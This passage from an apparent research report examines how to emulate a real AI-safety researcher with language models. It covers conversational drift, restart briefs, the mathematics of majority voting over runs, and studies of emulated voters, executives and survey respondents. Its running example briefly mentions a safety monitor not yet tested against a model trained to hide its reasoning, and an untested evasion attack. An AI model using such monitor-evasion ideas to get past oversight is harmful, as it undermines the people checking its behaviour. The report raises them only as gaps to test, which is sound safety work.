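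Models newer than GPT-4o lose accuracy too. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an update by Laban's team, in which the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. (These are relative losses, averaged over models and tasks, so they don't match the fall from 90% to 65%.) *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn answers. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), eight models scored an average of 36.3 percentage points lower when a task was spread over turns, though GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition.

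Training may close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered a single message. This raised its accuracy over several turns from 44.7% to 71.7%. The benefit of restarting therefore has to be measured again for each new model. Restarting may also improve a run's accuracy without bringing it closer to Brandt.

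### What the next run inherits

The one-page brief has to replace the work that a restarted run loses. Ding and colleagues tested how much such work helps in coding sessions. At 25 points, they compared a model that had the session's real history with one that had an equally long history from an unrelated task. The model with the real history filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately, mostly where the same task continued. They attribute the gain to the file paths, error messages and code in the history. Brandt's emulation likewise needs the monitor's false-alarm figures, which somebody has to give it.

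The old run could write a summary for the fresh one. Coding tools do something similar in compaction, which condenses a session's earlier history to save space. Ding and colleagues tested the model before and after 169 compactions in 57 real sessions and found that compaction did not reset the drift. At each point they copied the session, asked the copy unrelated questions (its favourite programming language, for example) and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the difference between that score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length. Compaction changed the gap by an average of −0.03.

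The average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, and judges from other model families disagreed about its sign. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat changes within 0.08, about half that gap, as negligible, so the result is stronger evidence against a complete reset than against a partial one. The result also concerns the assistant's own manner, which had become more personal and opinionated, and no one has run the same test on a persona such as Brandt's.

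One control experiment suggests why a summary might not help. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the model's manner about as much as the real history did, while histories without content did not. If the kind of material matters more than its order, a summary containing the same material could keep the shift going. The shift also sets in early and then declines slightly, so a short history is not necessarily safe.

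A summary of an emulated researcher's drifted run can preserve its conclusion as well as its manner. Suppose the drifted run writes, at turn 40, "The monitor performed well on internal logs; the open question is how fast to roll it out." Every fresh run that reads this starts by assuming that some rollout will happen. A better summary would be: "The monitor flagged 2% of 5,000 harmless transcripts. Nobody has tested it against a model trained to hide its reasoning." (The figures are invented.) If all sixteen runs read the first version, they share its error, and the vote counts that error sixteen times.

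Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. As worded, that request leaves out the model's own conclusions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, gives some support for leaving them out. Keeping only the user's messages reduced errors that came from the model's earlier statements, but keeping the model's replies helped it remember constraints that were easy to overlook. A brief should therefore omit the emulation's old verdicts, but whoever writes it should first search the replies for constraints that appear nowhere else.

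It should also describe the present state of the project and skip the history. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tested single messages that included a proposed change to the task and the decision to accept or reject it. Accuracy was lower than when the message stated the resulting task directly, by 5.7 points for accepted changes and 7.5 points for rejected ones. If the group considered a two-week trial and decided against it, a fresh run usually doesn't need to know.

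Even a careful brief reflects its writer's judgement about which facts matter, and the group may be consulting Brandt to notice a fact that others missed. If the logs fit in a single message, including them whole is safer. Otherwise, two people can write briefs independently, and the group can give each brief to half of the runs. Suppose seven of eight runs answer no with one brief and two of eight with the other. The difference would not be visible in the combined tally of nine to seven, but it probably comes from the briefs, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

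### How long to let a run go

None of these studies establishes a safe number of turns. The high-symptom persona lost 2.2 points between turns 6 and 12 and another 1.3 by turn 18. It may have lost some before turn 6 as well, because the single-reply workday stories averaged 20.0, though a story and a conversation are not quite comparable. Laban and colleagues found that splitting a task over two turns made two GPT-4o models much less reliable.

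The best starting point is therefore a one-turn run, in which a single message contains the brief, the evidence and the question. A group that needs longer runs can use the copying method to find its own limit. The group saves sessions at turns 5, 10, 20 and 40, puts the same test question to a copy of each, and compares the answers with those of fresh runs that have read the same evidence. The limit is the last turn at which the copies' answers match Brandt's as often as the fresh runs' answers do. The comparison needs dozens of sessions, because a handful would show only random variation.

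Reminders are an alternative when a session can't stop. Ding and colleagues largely restored the usual assistant manner with one short exchange telling the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. That would be the wrong reminder for Brandt, so a group would have to repeat her own description instead. When Leins and colleagues tried this with their simulated students, repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, while a general reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%.

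A third method worked much better. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour in the first four turns and wrote a few sentences about what had changed. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. For Brandt, the model might write that the last three replies proposed no experiment. Nobody seems to have compared these notes with restarting, but new conversations in the study began at around 27 points, and none of the reminders kept the score that high to the end.

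Some research does not fit into one message, however good the brief is. The group can divide it into stages and start each one fresh, with or without a vote in between. Each handover is another chance to pass on a mistaken conclusion, so stages should end with a result that is easy to state and check, such as a finished table of false alarms, rather than a half-formed opinion about the rollout.

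## How much voting can correct

Starting each run fresh removes most of the drift, but the runs still vary, and some errors recur in nearly all of them. How much a vote can correct depends on $q$, the fidelity of a single run on each question.

### The majority formula

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether to rely on the monitor, and an odd number of runs $N$. Suppose the runs are independent, so that each one matches Brandt with probability $q$ whatever the others answered. The probability that $k$ particular runs match her and the other $N-k$ do not is $q^k(1-q)^{N-k}$. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to pick those $k$ runs, and the vote gives her answer whenever $k$ is more than half of $N$, so

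$$P_N(q)=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{N-k}$$

With three runs and $q = 0.8$, all three match the researcher with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. With $q = 0.3$, the vote is right only 21.6% of the time, which is worse than the 30% of a single run.

Further runs push the result further in the same direction. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows this by adding two runs to an existing vote. They can change the result only if the vote so far had a margin of one. If Brandt's answer was behind by one, both new runs must match her to rescue it, and if it was ahead by one, both must miss to overturn it. The difference between the two probabilities is

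$$P_{N+2}(q)-P_N(q)=\binom{N}{(N+1)/2}\,[q(1-q)]^{(N+1)/2}\,(2q-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative. Each extra pair of runs raises the vote's accuracy toward 1 if $q$ is above one half, lowers it toward 0 if $q$ is below one half, and leaves it unchanged if $q$ is exactly one half. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. People who cite it in favour of voting tend to mention only the case above one half.

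If a coin toss settles ties, a vote among an even number of runs is exactly as accurate as a vote among one fewer, so adding a sixteenth run to fifteen does not improve accuracy.

When $q$ is just above one half, voting needs many runs to become reliable. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a standard bound, which limits the vote's error after $N$ runs to at most $e^{-2N(q-1/2)^2}$. At $q = 0.55$, this guarantees an error below one in a thousand only after about 1,400 runs. The bound is conservative, but the number of runs actually needed is still in the hundreds.

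### More than two answers

With several possible answers, Brandt's answer can win without a majority, as long as it is more frequent than any other single answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound for this case. If there are $A$ possible answers and the most frequent one leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$, the vote returns it with probability at least

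$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

Suppose the emulation picks among the four checks of the monitor with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The margin between the top two is 15 points, and the bound guarantees a 95% chance that voting returns the most likely check after 364 runs. A direct calculation shows that about 80 runs are needed, still far more than sixteen.

The result of a vote also depends on how the other runs are spread among wrong answers. If 40% of runs give Brandt's answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a very large vote is almost always wrong. If the 60% split evenly between two wrong answers, a vote of three is right 42.4% of the time (with random tie-breaking), and a very large vote is almost always right. Liu uses these cases to show that fidelity alone no longer determines the result of a vote.

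Emulated researchers are probably closer to the unfavourable case. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can scatter over many numbers, but runs that fail to answer as Brandt are likely to give the same default answer. In the percentages Park and colleagues published for their survey emulations, the default answer made up roughly four in five of the best emulation's errors on distinctive questions, although survey questions often offer few alternatives.

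An answer that wins a vote narrowly deserves suspicion. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) took five samples per problem from small language models and examined the cases where voting did harm. In 80% to 90% of those cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In 42% to 67% of them, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost the vote.

A vote also cannot return an answer that no run gave. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models gave sixteen responses to each of 150 questions. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen responses was right 87.7% of the time. So in more than half of the wrong votes, none of the responses was correct, and no way of choosing among them could have helped.

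### How the overall score hides a loss

Real test sets contain some questions with $q$ above one half and some with $q$ below it. In one of Liu's examples, $q = 0.8$ for 60% of the questions and $q = 0.3$ for the other 40%. Liu's paper isn't about emulating people, but the example fits Brandt well if the 40% are her distinctive questions. Every question has two options, so any wrong answer to a distinctive question is the default answer.

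| Runs | Brandt agrees with the default (60% of questions) | Distinctive questions (40%) | All questions | Vote matches the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 76% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% | 85% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% | 90% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.8% | 95% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5.0% | 61.7% | 98% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 1.7% | 60.7% | 99% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 100% |

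Five runs give the best overall score, three points above a single run, but accuracy on the distinctive questions falls from 30% to 16%. The overall score still rises because accuracy on the easier questions, which carry more weight, increases by 14 points.

After five runs the overall score falls, even though scores keep rising on the questions with $q = 0.8$ and falling on the distinctive ones, as before. Because 0.8 is far from one half, a few runs settle most of the first group, and each extra pair of runs eventually brings a gain about 0.64 times the previous one. The distinctive questions are closer to one half, and each loss on them is eventually about 0.84 times the previous one, so the losses continue after the gains have become negligible. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions likewise rose and then fell as the number of votes increased.

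A single run gives Brandt's distinctive answer three times in ten, but a vote over a thousand runs never does. The vote gives the same answers as the model with no persona and takes a thousand times as much compute. A group that compared one run with a thousand might still conclude that voting makes no difference, because it would find 60% both times.

### What correlated runs are worth

Averaging sixteen runs divides the scatter by four only if the runs are independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two runs, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one. The variance of the average is then

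$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Setting this equal to $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective number of runs, the number of independent runs whose average would be equally steady:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As $N$ grows, the effective number of independent runs approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it. At $\rho = 0.1$, sixteen runs are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 9.9. If the group averages Brandt's probability estimates and single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of sixteen runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 2 if the runs were independent. Adding more runs cannot bring it below 2.5.

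The same formula covers two situations that need different remedies. The runs in the table above are independent on any given question, but they tend to be right and wrong together across the test set because some questions are easier for all of them. Over the whole set, $\rho$ is 0.25, so the effective number of runs can't exceed four. Restarting more carefully wouldn't change this, because the runs already share only the question, the model and the prompt.

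Runs can also depend on one another within a single question. Suppose one person writes the brief for all of them. A good brief gives $q = 0.9$, a brief that leaves out the untested evasion attack gives $q = 0.2$, and either is equally likely. Before the brief is written, a run has a 55% chance of matching Brandt. A large vote over runs with the same brief matches her only half the time, because its result depends almost entirely on the brief. The group can remove this correlation by having a different person write the brief for each run. Each run would still have a 55% chance of matching her, but a vote of 101 independent runs would match her about 84% of the time, and a larger vote would do so more often.

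Correlation does not always limit accuracy. Aksu describes everything the runs share as a random factor $S$ and writes $p(S)$ for their accuracy once $S$ is fixed. If $p(S)$ is never exactly one half, then

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\Pr(\text{majority wrong})=\Pr\!\left(p(S)<\tfrac12\right)$$

However many runs are added, the majority vote's error cannot fall below this probability, which is 40% in Liu's example and 50% for the single brief. Suppose instead that the shared factor sets the runs' accuracy to either 60% or 90%, with equal probability. The correlation is then 0.12, which caps the effective number of runs at about eight, but the minimum error is zero, and the vote's error approaches it as runs are added. The effective number describes how steady the share of votes is, and putting it into the majority formula gives wrong answers. Four independent runs at the average fidelity of Liu's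 example would be right 64.8% of the time, but even an unlimited number of the actual correlated runs would be right only 60% of the time.

### Copies of one model and teams of different models

Sixteen runs of one emulation are a team of copies. In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues (2014) compared such teams with teams of different programs, using software that plays the board game Go. In their model, every position has a true ranking of the possible moves. Each program forms a biased version of that ranking, then casts a vote that varies randomly around it. Copies share the bias and differ only in the random variation. In this report's terms, the shared bias is constant error and the random variation is run-to-run scatter.

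A team of copies provably keeps making a fixed share of mistakes however large it grows, provided the bias has some minimum chance of misplacing the best move. A team of different programs approaches perfect play as it grows, but this result needs a stronger condition. At both stages, better moves must be more likely than worse ones to rank highly, and each program must draw its own bias.

The experiments used variants of one Go program, Fuego, with randomly chosen settings. Mixed teams combined different variants, while the other teams were copies of a single variant, picked at random for each game rather than for being the strongest. Teams played 1,000 games on a small board against the original Fuego. With five members, both kinds of team won about 40%, with no significant difference. With 25 members, mixed teams won 57% and teams of copies won 45.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that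 mixed teams fell well short of perfection partly because variants of one program may all misjudge the same positions.

For Brandt, the equivalent of a mixed team is to give the same starting prompt to models from different companies. This could help when the models' default answers differ. Suppose Brandt would pick the evasion test, and three models each pick it in 40% of runs. In the other 60%, the first model always picks the false-alarm audit, the second the transfer test and the third the logging check. A vote within any one model converges on the wrong check. In a pooled vote with equal numbers of runs from each model, the evasion test gets 40% and each of the other checks gets 20%, so her answer wins. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so a pooled vote converges on hers only if the models' average fidelity is above one half.

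However, different models share many of their errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed that an unobserved score lies behind each yes-or-no vote, and estimated the correlation between these scores. (This latent correlation differs from the $\rho$ in the formula for the effective number of runs.) Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and voting over three such samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Pairs of open models from different families still had a latent correlation of about 0.6.

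In their model, a large committee of judges that are each right with probability $p$ has an error of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is now the latent correlation. For judges who are 80% accurate, the error falls from 20% to about 18% at a correlation of 0.84, and to about 14% at 0.6. Different models are therefore better than copies, though far from independent. The models answered in one word, which leaves little room for scatter. When five of them reasoned before checking facts, the correlation between their repeated samples fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

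These correlations concern factual errors, but models could also share biases in how they emulate Brandt. If every model is more polite about company plans than she is, even a large mixed team will converge on the polite answer. A weaker model may also emulate her worse, so the group should test each model's fidelity on distinctive questions before adding it to the vote.

### Prompts, temperature and the number of runs

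Varying the starting prompt takes fewer resources than adding models. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested whether this improves voting on the 50 olympiad-level problems of AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. The open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem and voted on the answer. With one prompt for all attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures that included prompts to start with small cases or work backwards scored 40, 40 and 38. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. None of these prompt changes had an effect distinguishable from zero. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by about eight problems.

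Nitarach attributes the failure to the attempts already being uncorrelated, but the evidence for this is an artefact of how the study estimates correlation. It calculates a separate estimate for each problem from the number of correct attempts among $N$. If some attempts are right and some wrong, this estimate algebraically equals $-1/(N-1)$, regardless of how many are correct. It is therefore always −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight. A group that wants to measure dependence has to vary what the runs share, for example by giving half of them a different brief.

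A simpler explanation is that the alternative prompts were weaker, since most did worse than the original when used for all eight attempts. The same could happen with Brandt if the group wrote five descriptions of her and four were mediocre. The runs would vary more, but because most of them resembled her less. Varied wordings are useful mainly when the group suspects that one phrase is producing the answer, and it should then report the results for each wording separately.

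At temperature 0, the runs give almost identical answers, so voting changes little. Higher temperatures make the answers vary more, but the vote then removes that variation, so raising the temperature helps only if it makes Brandt's answer more frequent relative to the others. Nitarach's scores were 38, 40, 39.3 and 37 at temperatures of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with only one repetition at every setting except 1.0. These differences don't justify changing the temperature from the one at which the group tested the emulation.

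Adding runs can also make each run worse when time or money is limited. Giving gpt-oss-20b 32 attempts instead of eight, within the same five hours, lowered the accuracy of single attempts from 61% to 52% and the final score from 31 problems to 26. So four runs that read all the monitor's logs are probably better than sixteen that skim them.

If the group only wants a combined answer, five or seven runs provide most of the benefit of voting on questions where the chance of a run giving a particular answer is well away from one half. More runs are mainly useful for measuring how the emulation's answers divide, and even sixteen give only a rough estimate. An emulation that is evenly split between two answers will produce a tally at least as lopsided as eleven to five 21% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as thirteen to three 2% of the time.

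The number of runs per test question also limits what the group can predict. Liu proves that $J$ runs per question are enough to estimate the accuracy of votes with up to $J$ runs, but not, in general, the accuracy of larger votes, however many questions there are. A group that collects five runs on each of Brandt's 200 questions can compare votes of one, three and five runs, but can't tell from those results whether a vote of fifteen would be more or less accurate.

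### Keeping the runs apart

Letting the runs discuss the question before they vote might improve the result. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. Each copy answered, read answers from other copies and answered again, for up to five rounds. The tests covered three arrangements of which copies saw which others' answers.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
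|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Discussion was better than a single copy but worse than a plain vote, though it did win on some tasks. When the copies of Qwen had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for the vote. On school mathematics with different roles, the vote led 93.7% to 89.0%.

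Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a simple model of belief. Each copy starts with some points for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its points. After each round, it adds a point to an answer for each time it read that answer. If all the copies start out alike, the share of right answers a copy reads equals, on average, its existing belief in the right answer. Its expected belief in the right answer therefore stays the same from round to round (a martingale), although individual discussions can move towards the truth or away from it. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds.

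If the same held for Brandt's runs and all sixteen talked until they agreed, the chance that they agreed on her answer would equal the fidelity of a single run. On a distinctive question with $q = 0.3$, that would be better than a large independent vote, which is almost never right. But the group would see sixteen votes to none and could easily mistake that unanimity for strong evidence.

Discussion also undoes the advantage of using different models. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave optimisation problems to teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model did best on at least one problem. Once the models read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 within one round. Three discussion methods had, on average, done better than independent work in single-model teams, but they did worse than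 independent work in mixed teams. The benefit of mixing models is less certain than the convergence, because it almost disappears when one problem is left out.

A run that reads another run's answer or summary no longer starts fresh. If one run notices a fact that the others missed, such as a fault in the logs, the group can check it, add it to the brief and restart all the runs.

### Using the tally instead of the majority

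A majority vote reduces sixteen answers to one and discards the margin, which contains useful information on the invented test set above. Suppose the default answer leads by eleven to five. The probability of exactly that tally is 12% if Brandt agrees with the default and 21% if the question is distinctive. Since 40% of the questions are distinctive, the chance that this one is distinctive is 54%, so Brandt probably disagrees with the default even though it clearly won the vote.

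The group would therefore do better to choose the default answer only when at least twelve of the sixteen runs give it, and the other answer when fewer do.

| Rule for sixteen runs | Brandt agrees with the default | Distinctive questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with a coin toss for ties | 99.6% | 5.0% | 61.7% |
| Default needs at least twelve votes | 79.8% | 55.0% | 69.9% |

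The higher threshold loses some accuracy on questions where she agrees with the default and gains much more on those where she doesn't. To choose the threshold, the group needs her real answers to a set of test questions, and it has to check the rule on different questions. A threshold that suits yes-or-no questions about monitors may fail on other subjects.

The gain is this large only because the two fidelities, 0.8 and 0.3, let the runs' answers vary a lot. Li and Hai chose voting thresholds on half of their items and tested them on the other half. Across all their committees, these thresholds reduced the loss by about 16% compared with a simple majority. For committees made of repeated samples from one model, the reduction was only 2%, because those samples nearly always agreed and so produced few split votes such as eleven to five.

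## What repeated emulations of real people have shown

Voting across runs can improve on a single run only where the runs disagree. Several groups have asked an emulation of a real person the same question more than once, in a fresh run each time, and compared the answers with what the person had said. The people were voters, finance executives, security professionals and ordinary survey respondents. Because the questions were short, these studies measure how much the answers vary between runs and what error stays constant across them, but not drift.

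### Five runs per voter

The closest test is in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026). The researchers emulated 10,912 people who had reported their vote in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B six facts about each person (race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics) and required each model to name one of the two main candidates. They ran each model five times per voter and took the majority answer.

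Claude named the same candidate in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The table compares the first run with the vote of all five runs. The gender error is the gap between the emulated and reported Democratic share among men or among women, whichever is larger.

| Model and election | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of five | Gender error, one run | Gender error, vote of five |
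|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Claude, 2016 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Claude, 2020 | 84.7% | 84.8% | 10.7 points | 10.6 points |
| Llama, 2012 | 78.6% | 79.5% | 12.7 points | 12.0 points |
| Llama, 2016 | 81.8% | 82.5% | 14.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Llama, 2020 | 85.1% | 85.8% | 5.2 points | 4.9 points |

Voting across runs made practically no difference for Claude. In 2020 Claude got about 780 of the 5,141 voters wrong, but its runs disagreed about only around 20 voters, so they were unanimous on at least 97% of the voters it got wrong. Llama's runs disagreed more often, and voting raised its accuracy by just under one point in each election. Llama's largest error for any racial group fell from 16.9 to 13.6 points in 2020, but that error was measured on 88 Native American voters. Neither model's largest error for a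 racial group changed significantly in any election.

The gender errors that remained after the vote across repetitions exaggerated a real difference. Women in the 2020 sample voted Democratic about 5.5 points more often than men, but in Claude's emulation the gap was about 20 points. When Claude was given only a voter's gender, the gap was 100 points, because every woman voted for Biden and every man for Trump in all 20 repetitions. A model can therefore give the same answer 20 times when all it knows about a person is their gender.

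Changing the profile affected the errors much more than repetition did. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the profile, Claude's gender error in 2020 fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points, with hardly any change in accuracy. Leaving out race made the results worse for Black voters, whose emulated Democratic share went from within 1 point of the reported share to 18.5 points below it. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

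So constant error can depend on single words in the starting prompt, and it is hard to guess which words will help. The error also isn't always towards the default answer. If the prompt introduces Brandt as a sceptic, her emulation may reject more proposals than she would, and every run will share the exaggeration.

As in other tests with one-word answers and short profiles, the runs probably varied less than runs of an emulated researcher would. The accuracy may also overstate how well the models emulate voters, since they may have partly recalled figures that newspapers and academics published on how each demographic group voted in these elections.

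### Averaging instead of counting

Qi and colleagues also compared the majority vote with probability averaging. The majority vote reduces each voter's five runs to one ballot and adds up the ballots. Probability averaging keeps the split, so a voter whose runs favour the Democrat by three to two counts as 0.6 of a Democratic vote.

Majority voting and averaging can give different totals across many questions. Suppose Brandt would reject 60 of 100 proposals, and each run of her emulation has a 60% chance of rejecting any given proposal. With many runs per proposal, the majority vote rejects all 100. Averaging gives the correct total of 60, although it doesn't identify which 60 she would reject. On a single yes-or-no question, the two methods pick the same answer, because an average above one half means that most runs gave that answer.

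Averaging also comes with a guarantee. If $\theta$ is the true share and $\hat\theta_k$ is the share that run $k$ produces on its own, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\theta_k-\theta\right|\le\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat\theta_k-\theta\right|$$

The averaged share is never further from the truth than the single runs are on average, but a majority vote can be. The majority vote did worse than the average run in 16 of the 46 demographic groups compared, and in one group it did worse than every single run.

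The choice of method hardly mattered in practice. When a model misjudged a voter, it usually did so in most of its runs, so the runs split nearly five to none and both methods gave almost the same total. Switching methods changed Llama's largest group errors by at most 1.4 points, in no consistent direction. The guarantee is also weak when every run errs the same way, because the bound is then large too.

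### Executives and security experts

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to emulate named chief financial officers of public companies. They used 6,075 answers that these executives gave to a quarterly survey between 2002 and 2025, rating their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model received the executive's name, job title and company details, along with any earlier survey answers, up to 12. It could also search the web for information from before the survey date. The researchers asked for each forecast three times and used the average.

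About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between survey responses and only 4% was between repeated calls, so calls about the same executive had a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, compared with 16.5 points among real executives answering in the same quarter. Averaging repeated calls therefore had little variation to remove.

The 96% does not by itself show that the emulation distinguished between the executives, because some of the variance between responses comes from the date. Everyone's optimism falls in a bad year. For executives answering the survey for the first time, whose prompts contained no earlier answers, the emulated answers within a quarter had only 26% of the real spread. That is a standard deviation of about 4 points, hardly more than the scatter between calls. The three calls agreed largely on a number that would have suited any finance chief that quarter.

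Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, studied opinions closer to a researcher's. Six professionals from security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks, answered questions about using AI in their work. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, then imitated them in ten runs each. The researchers combined the runs by taking the most common answer, or the median for ratings.

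When a model imitated the same expert repeatedly, its runs overlapped only partly, and the combined answers were little like the expert's own. The experts often disagreed with one another, while the models drifted towards moderate answers and generic best practice, even when imitating different people. In Brandt's case, generic best practice would be the staged rollout.

The models were much more consistent when they estimated percentages for whole groups of practitioners, giving nearly identical figures across runs. But most models missed the real percentages by a wide margin. They also failed to follow the changes in an annual industry survey between 2017 and 2025. Stable group figures therefore do not show that the emulation of any one person is stable, or that the figures are right.

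The experiment has weaknesses as a test of repeated runs. It included only six experts, and its models were old by 2026. The prompt template also had a model play the whole group and number each expert's answers, so the emulated experts shared a context. In the procedure for Brandt, each run must contain only one person.

### Agreement with the description

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined what emulations base their answers on. They built 14,000 emulations of respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. Each prompt listed 31 facts about one person, 21 of which were values, such as how much the person cares about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, politics and religion. For 1,000 of the people, GPT-5-mini answered every question three times.

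On average, two runs of GPT-5-mini gave identical answers 70.5% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 92%, on how interested the person was in politics, because the model gave nearly everybody the same answer. It answered "quite interested" for 89% of the people it emulated, while only 33% of the real people chose that option. One in five real people was not interested at all, compared with one in a thousand emulations.

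Two runs of the same emulated person gave exactly the same religiosity rating, on a 0-to-10 scale, only 52% of the time. Yet 93% of the variance was between emulated people, because the differences between runs were small compared with the differences between people. Exact agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether emulations of different people are distinguishable.

It is possible to estimate how much averaging would have helped. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between single emulated answers and the real people's answers, and $s$ the share of the emulation's variance that lies between people. The average of $K$ runs then has a correlation of

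$$r_K=\frac{r_1}{\sqrt{s+(1-s)/K}}$$

For GPT-5-mini, $r_1$ was 0.26 and $s$ averaged 0.825 over the 15 questions. Averaging three runs would therefore reach about 0.28, and averaging more could not raise it beyond about 0.29. A simple regression, fitted to other respondents' answers and given the same 31 facts, reached 0.44. The profiles therefore contained information about the people that the emulation didn't use and that averaging couldn't recover.

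The emulations relied heavily on whichever profile fact sounded most like the question. When Suchecki and Florès asked about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers. It accounted for 25% in the real people's answers, and their country mattered more. On reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% for the model and 14% for the people. In a further experiment, withholding the three most influential facts for each question cut the variation that the profile explained by about half.

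So agreement between runs can reflect the wording of the description, as well as the person's view or the default answer. Suppose the starting prompt says that Brandt distrusts reassuring test results, and the group asks about a monitor that has just done well in a test. That description may settle the answer in all sixteen runs, even if this particular test would have convinced her.

### How much of the person gets through

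*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested longer descriptions. GPT-4.1 received each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters covering personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and many other topics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and GPT-4.1, acting as each person's digital twin, answered the same questions.

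The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
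| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, the twins missed by about 1.5 points on average, and the model with no personal information missed by about 1.6. The 500 answers gave no significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. (The correlation in the third row isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

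The twins' answers also varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers differed by 0.252 of the scale from those of the people they imitated, by 0.175 from the model's default answers, and by 0.132 from those of emulations given only demographics. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the twins, because people's answers vary from day to day in ways no emulation could predict, but the twins' answers were still clearly pulled toward the model's default.

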